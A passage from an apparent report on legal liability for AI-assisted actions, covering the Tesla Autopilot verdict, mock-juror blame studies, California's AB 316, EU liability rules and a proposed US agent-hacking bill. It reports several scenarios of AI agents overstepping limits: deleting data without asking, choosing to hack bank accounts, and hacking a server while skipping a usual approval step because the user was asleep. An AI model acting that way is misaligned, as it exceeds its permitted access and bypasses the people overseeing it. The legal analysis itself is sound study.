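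Small losses can also add up. If a software change led the agent to buy the wrong size for 100,000 people in one weekend, each would lose only $115, but together they would lose $11.5 million. A provider that had set aside $1.15 per purchase would have only $115,000 from those orders to cover the loss. Insurance could spread such a loss, but an insurer would want to know why it happened and who had approved the change, so someone would still have to explain that decision.

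For serious or irreversible purchases, a designer could require the user to be present and approve the finished basket. This gives her a chance to use what she knows, provided the screen states the consequence, such as "size 8, cannot be returned". Requiring approval for every pair of socks would cause the same approval fatigue as Claude Code's prompts. A company that refunds small mistakes has less need to ask about them, so refunds could make the serious approvals safer by reducing that fatigue.

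## How juries divide fault between user and maker

In many US injury cases, a jury can find several people or companies partly at fault. It gives each a percentage of the fault, which the court uses to work out who pays. When someone was relying on an AI system, the jury may have to divide the fault between that user and the company that made the system.

A federal jury in Miami divided fault between a driver and Tesla in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The case involved Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. A driver who switches Autopilot on approves a whole stretch of driving in advance rather than each movement of the wheel, much as some Claude Code users switch off permission checks before they start work.

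### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was commuting in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone during a call and reached for it. The Autopian reports that the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction in the Florida Keys and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe with a couple standing next to it. The Tesla was going about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told the court that he "jammed on the brakes" when he realised the car had left the road.

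Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports that Autopilot was on but failed to detect the parked Tahoe. A more accurate system that recognised the Tahoe and braked in time could have saved Benavides Leon.

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, sued McGee separately and settled with him, according to Fortune (2025). At the trial against Tesla, their two main complaints about Autopilot's design were that Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's publicity led people to overestimate what the system could do.

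None of these complaints depended on how well Autopilot detected obstacles. A car that detected them no better might have avoided the crash if it had blocked Autopilot on that road or made McGee look up in time.

### Why McGee's admission did not clear Tesla

McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, and Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in its favour without a trial. In June 2025, she let the most important claims go ahead. She wrote that the admission did not automatically make McGee solely responsible, "particularly given McGee's testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision" (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

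An accident can have more than one cause. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular act or omission. McGee would have avoided the crash if he had kept his eyes on the road, but stronger safeguards from Tesla might also have prevented it. The plaintiffs also used McGee's inattention in their case against Tesla, arguing that the design made it too easy for drivers to stop paying attention.

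Bloom also let the jury consider whether Tesla had warned drivers properly. The owner's manual appeared to give clear warnings, but drivers had to read it on the car's touchscreen, and the plaintiffs argued that this made the warnings hard to find. The office worker at the boiler firm, who never saw the three-year rule, had a similar problem.

Bloom dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation and a claim that the car had a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from Tesla's own design. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, says the trial turned on whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla's marketing justified punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

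### Tesla's argument

Tesla argued that McGee caused the crash. Before the trial, it said that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and resembled many others that distracted drivers had caused "since cellphones were invented". At trial, it argued that no driver-assistance system of this type could have prevented the collision. If that is right, any faults in Tesla's design did not cause the death.

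After the verdict, Tesla asked Bloom to rule in its favour or, failing that, to order a new trial or amend the judgment. In its motion, Tesla argued that the verdict was contrary to "basic Florida tort law, the Due Process Clause, and common sense" (Electrek, 2026). It also complained that the plaintiffs had misled the jury by citing chief executive Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot.

The $243 million crash verdict against Tesla also matters to other manufacturers. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) describes a brief in which a trade association argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent drivers' reckless behaviour. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) describes another brief, in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups warn that such verdicts could discourage companies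 from developing new products.

Tesla's argument works well for a driver who would have searched for his phone in any car, but less well for one who took his eyes off the road because he thought the car would stop by itself. McGee's testimony puts him closer to the second driver, although it also made his own behaviour look more reasonable. His understanding of Autopilot was therefore central to Tesla's responsibility as well as his own.

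### The split and the money

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Reuters (2025), it set compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at $129 million. Tesla owed about $42.6 million of this. McGee's share was about $86.4 million, but he was not a defendant and would not have to pay it. The plaintiffs received only whatever he had paid them in the settlement, in addition to what Tesla owed.

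Each percentage point of fault was worth $1.29 million. Tesla was still liable, but McGee's inattention reduced the compensatory damages the company owed by two-thirds.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, 82% of the total. This amount depended on what jurors thought of Tesla's conduct, and the court did not reduce it by McGee's share of the fault. According to Marquette University Law School, the trial included suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, and evidence about earlier crashes and the company's exaggerated claims for Autopilot.

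The victim's identity also mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. Benavides Leon, by contrast, was a bystander who had never agreed to rely on the system. If McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla, the same 67% finding would have left him with no compensation in most states, even though Tesla's design and share of fault would have been the same.

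Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. In February 2026, Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese account of an Electrek report. The division of fault could then affect the punitive damages. The limit would be about $128 million if the court tripled only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, but the punitive award would already be within the limit if the court tripled the full $129 million.

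The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was again blaming McGee's recklessness.

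### Blaming the AI itself

The Miami jury divided all the fault between McGee and Tesla. It could not assign any to Autopilot, because software is not a legal person and cannot pay damages. If some jurors blamed the software, the verdict does not show whether they added that blame to Tesla's share or to McGee's.

To study how jurors divide blame between an AI's user and its maker, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 US adults online as mock jurors and taught them a simplified legal test of fault. A party was at fault if it had acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

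Each participant judged two of four scenarios, in which a victim sued both the user of an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. One scenario resembles the boiler firm's deletion. Two business owners share a web server. One owns an electronics store and manages the server, but ignores two emails that recommend backups and clear labels. The other, a restaurant owner, gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the store's data. The agent finds the server full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the store, which loses $100,000.

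Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 190 participants passed the attention checks in both scenarios, and 69 of them (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants did so most often when the AI had directly contributed to the loss. The AI received some blame in 37.1% of judgements about the deleted data, but in only 9.5% of those about a weight-loss plan, where the AI had given safe advice and the user had added a dangerous suggestion of his own.

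Participants who blamed the AI did not always excuse the company. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deletion and the company none, because the company was not directly involved. Another gave the AI 35% but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. People who thought their everyday AI systems had minds were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI in the scenarios.

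### How blame leakage reduces compensation

Once people could no longer blame the AI, they shifted some of its blame to the user or the victim. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Blame that shifts to the user resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but blame can also shift to a victim who never operated the system.

For example, three participants judged a scenario in which an author emails his unpublished novel to friends, including an editor. The editor uploads it to a chatbot to get feedback, the chatbot company trains its AI on the text, and other users extract long passages and post them online. The author loses a $100,000 book deal. All three first gave 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI, but they then divided the AI's 15% differently.

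The table applies their answers to the $100,000 loss, assuming that the author's own share is deducted from his compensation. In the first two money columns, each defendant pays only its own share. The last column applies joint and several liability, under which the author can collect everything he is owed from any defendant at fault.

| Where the AI's 15% went | Final fault: author / company / editor | Author receives if both pay | Author receives if the editor has no money | Same, with joint and several liability |
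|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| To all three in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| More to the author and editor | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The author always recovers less when blame shifts to him, but blame that shifts to the editor costs him money only if the editor can't pay, which is more likely for an individual than for an AI company. In the table's worst case, the author gets $30,000 instead of the $55,000 he would have received if the company had taken all of the AI's blame. In a state that bars recovery by a victim with any fault, he would get nothing in every row.

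How common leakage is depends on where the AI's share of fault should have gone. If the company should take on all of it, as an employer does with an employee's share, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgements (73%). It went only to the victim in 23 of these, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. This measure counts the second row of the table as leakage, although that participant had only scaled up the remaining shares until they added up to 100%.

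Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted only the judgements in which the victim or user received more than a proportional increase. That left 26 of 95, or 27%. This lower figure is probably the fairer measure of how jurors behave, because US courts usually divide an insolvent defendant's share in proportion to the others' fault. Those 26 are about 7% of all 389 judgements that passed the attention checks, since most participants never blamed the AI.

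Some of the changes may also have come from people reconsidering their first answers. The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still included, so it cannot show how much the answers would have changed without removing the AI.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and users who negligently deploy or use generative AI. As the table shows, this would protect a victim when the user has no money, but it would not restore what the victim loses when the blame moves to him. It could also be hard on a small AI company, which could have to pay for the whole loss if a jury found it 1% at fault and a penniless user 99%.

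### When the AI chooses the means

People also judge a user differently depending on how much he decided himself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and US about a fictional AI that hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. In one version, Brown tells the AI to get money by breaking into the accounts. In another, he only tells it to "generate money quickly", and it chooses to hack. In a third, he mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI decides both to seek money and to steal it.

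Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the scores do not add up to 100. Carro and Lagnado later ran new versions with other participants and added the company that had developed the AI. In versions where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had learned from tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but still released it. In versions where the AI chose the hacking, the developer had failed to test it properly.

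| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 86.7 | 47.4 | Not included |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 49.7 | 73.7 | Not included |
| AI chose goal and means | 49.4 | 73.2 | Not included |
| User chose goal and means, developer included | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means, developer included | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

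Participants blamed Brown far less when he had not chosen the hacking. Whether he had set the goal made almost no further difference. This fits Walton's account of authorship. But even when the AI had chosen everything, Brown's average score was close to 50, though he had done little more than talk about his political plans.

Adding a developer reduced Brown's blame from 49.7 to 36.4 when the AI had chosen the means, but not when he had ordered the hacking himself. The AI's score did not fall significantly in either case. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human party reduces the user's blame but not the AI's. The evidence for that difference is weak, because the drop in Brown's score was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and a direct test did not show that his score had fallen more than the AI's.

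The reduction is still surprising because the version with the developer gave people a new reason to blame Brown. He had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked, even though the developer expected users to supervise it closely. Participants apparently thought the missing safety tests mattered more.

Describing the AI in more detail had an even larger effect. When Carro and Lagnado presented it as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out, Brown's blame fell to 28.2, although his actions were the same. A user's lawyer might therefore benefit from explaining every component of the system to the jury, while a developer's lawyer might prefer to call the system a tool.

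In another version, the AI told Brown to make money quickly, and he decided to hack the banks. Participants gave him 93.8 points of blame, compared with 73.7 for the AI when it made the same decision. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer than AI to refuse.

They also argue that their results count against the responsibility gap, since people still blamed humans when the AI had acted on its own. That does not answer Matthias, because people can blame someone who does not deserve it.

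### Where the findings conflict

The Miami jury put twice as much fault on the user, McGee, as on the maker, Tesla, but Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer more than twice as much as the user, Brown, when the AI had chosen the means. Both men had stopped supervising a system that was meant to be supervised. One likely reason for the difference is that every driver knows what can happen when nobody watches the road, whereas few people would expect a request for money to end in a bank robbery. Participants rated Brown's ability to foresee the harm at only 25 out of 100.

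Experiments about cars have produced conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Awad and others in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes, and work by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more. Outside driving, Carro and Lagnado cite one study in which people held AI more responsible than the humans who worked with it on everyday tasks, and a healthcare study in which people blamed humans and AI about equally. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that jurors are harsher or more lenient towards machines.

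The studies probably disagree partly because they asked different questions. Carro and Lagnado asked everyone to score the AI's blame, and the score averaged over 70 when the AI had chosen the means. Nguyen and colleagues gave people a legal definition of fault and asked them to divide it into shares that added up to 100%. About two-thirds never assigned the AI any. Someone can feel angry at software without thinking it failed to take reasonable care.

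People agree more on who is most at fault than on how much fault to assign. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. When a participant's answers were more unfavorable to one party than to another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When the answers were identical for two parties, their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. A lawyer might predict from the facts that a jury will blame the driver more than the carmaker, but it is much harder to predict whether the driver's share will be 57% or 67%. In the Tesla case, that ten-point difference was worth $12.9 million.

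### What experiments leave out

In experiments like these, researchers can change one fact at a time and ask many people about the result. No court will retry McGee's case with a different design of Autopilot, and no verdict form will include a question about how much the software was to blame. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a particular fact, such as who chose the means, can change people's judgements.

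The results from Nguyen and colleagues are much weaker evidence of what a jury would decide. The study gave participants a one-paragraph account of what had happened, while the two sides in the Tesla case disagreed over whether any design could have prevented the crash. The Miami jurors sat through a trial of about three weeks and had to agree on a single split of fault. The study's participants answered alone and typically spent 48 minutes on the whole study. None of their scenarios involved a death, and they did not have to face a grieving family. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were more educated than an ordinary jury.

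Real verdicts and experiments may also differ in whether jurors adjust the percentages to get the payment they want. In the final part of their study, Nguyen and colleagues explained how fault would determine payment and showed the amounts on screen as participants changed their answers. Some participants had rules with a sharp cut-off, such as one that gives a victim nothing if he is at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of 258 judgements under these rules crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that did not know about it. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to be paid. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it pay for the user too. This participant justified the change by assuming that the company had promised to keep the data safe, which the scenario did not mention.

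Best and Donohue compared real verdicts in a 2012 study that Nguyen and colleagues cite. Juries were less likely to put the victim's share of fault above 50% where that would rule out any compensation than where it would only reduce compensation in proportion. The places they compared may have differed in other ways. But jurors who have spent weeks in a room with an injured person may have a stronger reason to keep that person's share from exceeding 50% than someone answering questions online.

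## Laws that assign responsibility for AI-assisted actions

Legislators can settle in advance some of the questions the Miami jury had to decide, such as whom a victim can sue and which defenses are allowed. Several recent laws and bills do this for AI. They mostly address harm rather than user approval, so the boiler firm's deletion is a useful test of how much an approval counts under them.

Suppose one of the 600 customers who lost their records misses his annual safety check. His boiler leaks carbon monoxide that winter and puts him in hospital. He wants compensation for his injury, the other 599 want the service they paid for, and the firm wants compensation for its lost business, but none of them can sue the agent.

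### California's ban on blaming the AI

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount after booking. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* reports that the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

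California's AB 316, signed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bans a version of this argument. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office (2025), in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, gave as one reason the cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the person suing may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI broadly, as machine-based systems with varying autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs affecting physical or virtual environments. This would include the boiler firm's agent.

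According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, offer evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The California Legislature amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence the ban does not affect. The customer still has to prove his case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that Californians were already responsible for injuries they caused through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that victims brought the injury on themselves. AB 316 removes a defence in such cases but does not create a new duty.

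If the poisoned customer sued both the firm and the designer in California, neither could defend itself solely by arguing that the agent came up with the three-year rule on its own. The designer could still argue that the firm knew about the prepaid plans and let one office worker delete thousands of records. The worker's click would support that argument and count mainly against her employer, since employers usually have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. The firm could answer that she had no way to see the rule.

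AB 316 bars a designer from pleading that the agent acted autonomously, but lets it plead that nobody could have foreseen the agent's choice. The two arguments may be hard to tell apart, but a defendant who makes the second has to discuss its own conduct, including what it tested and what it knew. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a pending lawsuit in which a nonprofit sued OpenAI under California law over hacking by the company's agents. In response, OpenAI has pointed to the technical report it published, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model. AB 316 allows such arguments about how careful the company was.

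Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Its practical effect could be small, since the argument failed for Air Canada. The law also cannot control whom people blame instead. When mock jurors could no longer blame an AI, some assigned part of its share of the blame to the user or the victim.

### Europe's liability for defective software

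The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if they were careful. It expressly counts software as a product, so a company that makes an AI agent is a manufacturer. Member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

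A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it keeps learning after sale. The poisoned customer could argue that software which deletes records without showing why it chose them is unsafe. The designer would reply that it sold an office tool and that nobody expects a database cleaner to prevent gas leaks. The customer's argument would be stronger if the designer had marketed the product to firms that schedule safety checks.

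Only certain losses count, and only individuals can claim them:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The customer's carbon monoxide poisoning | Yes, as personal injury, which also includes medically recognised psychological harm |
| The boiler firm's deleted records | No, because the firm is a company and used the data for work |
| The service that the other 599 customers paid for | No, because this is a purely financial loss |
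| Family photos that an agent deletes from a home computer | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |

The boiler firm therefore has to rely on its contract with the vendor, which probably makes the firm responsible for the agent's output. The 599 customers have a simpler remedy in contract law. They can hold the firm to its promise of an annual check, usually regardless of who deleted the dates.

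Victims have trouble proving a defect when the evidence is on the maker's servers. The Business Times points out that tracing the cause of an agent's mistake can require training data, system logs and proprietary code that ordinary consumers cannot access. Under the directive, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.

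The directive also says a court must presume that the product was defective if the company withholds evidence that it had to disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the company discloses evidence, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

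Under the directive, the worker's approval would not reduce what the designer owed the poisoned customer, because a manufacturer remains fully liable to an injured person even if a third party helped to cause the harm. The designer could then try to recover part of the money from the boiler firm under national law. A "solely responsible" clause would not protect the designer from the customer's claim either, because the directive bars manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people.

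Approval matters more if the person who approved the action also suffered the loss, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Someone who approved the deletion of her own family photos could therefore receive less compensation, and the court would have to consider what she could have understood from the screen.

### Rules for decisions about people

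The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, contains the most direct requirement that a human overseer be able to understand an AI system. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk systems, or put them on the market under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

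Most high-risk systems are either systems for listed purposes, such as choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and policing, or AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Walton's recruiter, who works from a ranked list of applicants, would normally be covered. The boiler firm's worker would not, because cleaning up a customer database is not a listed purpose.

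These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The duties for the listed purposes would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

If the two articles did apply to the boiler firm, the designer would struggle to defend its screen, because nobody could interpret "4,300 inactive customers" correctly without knowing what made a customer inactive. The firm would have to show that it had trained the worker and given her the authority to refuse. But Article 14 requires a design that enables people to understand the system, not proof that anyone understood a particular decision. A recruiter with excellent training and a clear screen could still approve 200 rejections without looking at them.

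The AI Act lets regulators fine companies that break it, but does not itself give victims a right to compensation. A victim of physical or psychological injury may still benefit indirectly, because a breach of mandatory safety requirements can trigger the presumption of defect under the Product Liability Directive.

Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer of an AI system according to their relative fault. If a recruitment tool discriminated, for example, its developer might be responsible for the faulty ranking and the employer for ignoring signs of trouble. But the law is aimed narrowly at automated decisions that seriously affect people's lives, such as whether they get a job. It would almost certainly not cover deleting old customer records, even if the deletion put someone in hospital.

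### The agent that broke into a server

A May 2026 discussion paper from Singapore includes an example in which, unlike in the boiler case, nobody approved the action. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority had convened a group of lawyers and technologists to consider who should be liable for what agents do. According to a Business Times column by the chief technology officer of the government agency GovTech, the paper describes a personal assistant agent told to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The agent cannot reach her data because a server is down for maintenance, so it hacks the server and gets the data, but leaks other people's personal information.

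The agent's record of its reasoning showed that it would normally have checked with the user before taking such a serious step. It went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. The product therefore normally asked for approval, but it did not prevent the agent from acting without it. Even a user who read permission prompts unusually carefully would not have been protected.

If an AI agent asked to book a class attacked a cloud provider's server, a person whose data leaked would struggle to win a negligence claim. The Business Times explains that the model's developer has never heard of the cloud provider, so it is unclear whether the developer owed anyone there a duty of care. A defendant needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, but a cyberattack is very different from booking a class. The cause could also be the user's instruction, a gap in the deployer's safety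 rules, or something the model learned in training.

In an earlier Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at 250 times the market rate after a glitch. The court looked at what the programmer had intended, which made sense because the program followed its code exactly. This approach offers limited help with AI agents, because their makers may have had no intention about the step that caused the harm.

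Criminal law has the same difficulty with intent. Dickinson Wright notes that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law at issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, prohibits intentional access without authorisation. Victims can sue if they lose at least $5,000, but intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The sleeping user would have a similar defence because she did not mean to break in, even if a court held that she accessed the server through her tool, as the Ninth Circuit said of Perplexity's users.

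Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not make clear who is liable. The question became urgent in the United States after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would extend the anti-hacking law to hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that operators, who run agents, would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys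 general could also sue to stop offenders.

It is unclear whose recklessness would make an operator liable. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent "recklessly causes" the damage, but recklessness normally means that a person knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. Hawley's own description, in a newspaper article summarised by MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under Hawley's description, the woman who asked for a class and went to bed would probably not be liable unless she had reason to expect trouble, but under MeriTalk's she might be, because she knowingly ran the agent.

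The test for developers is easier for a prosecutor to meet. Companies now routinely test their leading models for hacking ability, so they could seldom claim they had no reason to know about it. Most disputes would be about whether their safeguards were reasonable. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) describes an October discussion for congressional staff and others at which legal and technology experts warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

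The bill would not help the boiler firm's customers. The agent had permission to use the database and the worker agreed to the deletion, so the firm could hardly claim that someone had hacked it. Her approval has legal force, however little she understood, because the agent was acting on her own employer's system. A user cannot give the same permission for a stranger's server. If the agent in Singapore had woken its user and she had sleepily tapped "allow", the break-in would still have been unauthorised, and she would have been at greater legal risk than if she had slept through it.

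The bill has not become law. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still describing what would happen if it passed, and noted that the United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

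Its prospects may improve, since Democrats won both chambers in November. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats may get help from some Republicans, but that President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Those majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes.

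### Looking behind the agent's behaviour

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way for courts to find the human choices behind an agent's action. Their earlier article favoured strict liability or no-fault compensation for harms with tangled causes. This one keeps the existing legal tests of fault and suggests new evidence for meeting them. A court would examine three features of the system, each standing in for something that the law normally looks for in a person:

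- how it pursued its goal, in place of intent
- what it was able to predict, in place of foresight
- what safeguards it had, in place of the care a reasonable person would take

The court would then determine how the developer, deployer, user and any other AI systems contributed to the harm, and divide responsibility among the people and companies. The AI would remain property, with no rights or duties.

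Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and too general for her to count as the one who copied the material, and she had no practical means of supervising the agents. The developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Each party can cite the agent's independence in its defense, although the developer chose how freely the agent could create other agents.

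Under operational agency, a user's failure to intervene does not excuse a developer whose design hid what the system was doing. This closely fits the boiler case. The agent used its own rule to pursue the goal of clearing out old records. Its access to the whole database might have let it predict that some of those customers were still due a safety check. The product's safeguard was a pause for approval that showed only a count and two words. A court could conclude that the pause gave the worker no real opportunity to catch the mistake, and assign more of the fault to the developer.

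The same analysis could help a designer whose approval screen gave the worker more information. If the screen had shown "no invoice in three years", she would have had what she needed to object, and her failure to do so would weigh more heavily against her. Operational agency therefore gives companies a reason to make approval screens informative, which AB 316 and the Hawley–Murphy bill do only indirectly.

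The proposal's weakness is its dependence on records. The Singapore agent left an account of its reasoning, but many products keep nothing as useful, as Farrag and Saber found for coding agents. If courts treated an agent's predictions as evidence of what its maker should have foreseen, some makers might record fewer of them. The proposal would work better alongside a rule like the EU directive's, under which courts may apply a presumption against a company that withholds evidence. Mukherjee and Chang's three features may also conflict, as when a system predicts a harm accurately but has no safeguard that acts on the prediction.

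### How the rules compare

| Law or document | Status in early December 2026 | Who is responsible | Does a user's approval shield anyone? | Must the approver understand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Any developer, modifier or user who is liable under existing law | Not automatically, but it can be evidence of someone else's fault | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | National rules due to apply from 9 December 2026 | Mainly the manufacturer, without proof of carelessness | Not against an injured third party, but an approver's own fault can reduce her compensation | No |
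| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | The provider for the design, the deployer for choosing and supporting overseers | No, both duties remain | She must be able to, but nobody has to show that she did |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Enacted, with a narrow scope | Developer and deployer, by relative fault | It could affect each company's share | Not as a condition of dividing fault |
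| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced on 1 October 2026, not law | Reckless operators, and developers without reasonable safeguards | Probably only if the approver had the right to permit the access | No, though what she knew could affect her own liability |
| Singapore's discussion paper | Published in May 2026, not binding | Explores the question without making a rule | In its class-booking example, nobody approved | Not applicable |

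Among these rules, only the AI Act imposes a general duty to help approvers understand what they are overseeing, and it is the furthest from taking effect. Under the others, an approver's understanding is mostly one piece of evidence about who was careless. That may be sensible, since a court can check what a screen displayed much more easily than what a user was thinking when she clicked. But it also allows a company to comply with most of these rules while its users approve actions they do not understand, as long as no one is harmed.

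### Whether makers or users should pay

Supporters of holding AI developers and designers liable say that it leads to safer products. Senator Hawley compares AI agents with other goods whose manufacturers have to pay when faults injure people. Before the hacking bill, he and Senator Dick Durbin had proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that victims could bring product liability claims. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office, Durbin argues that the threat of lawsuits would force companies to design with safety in mind.

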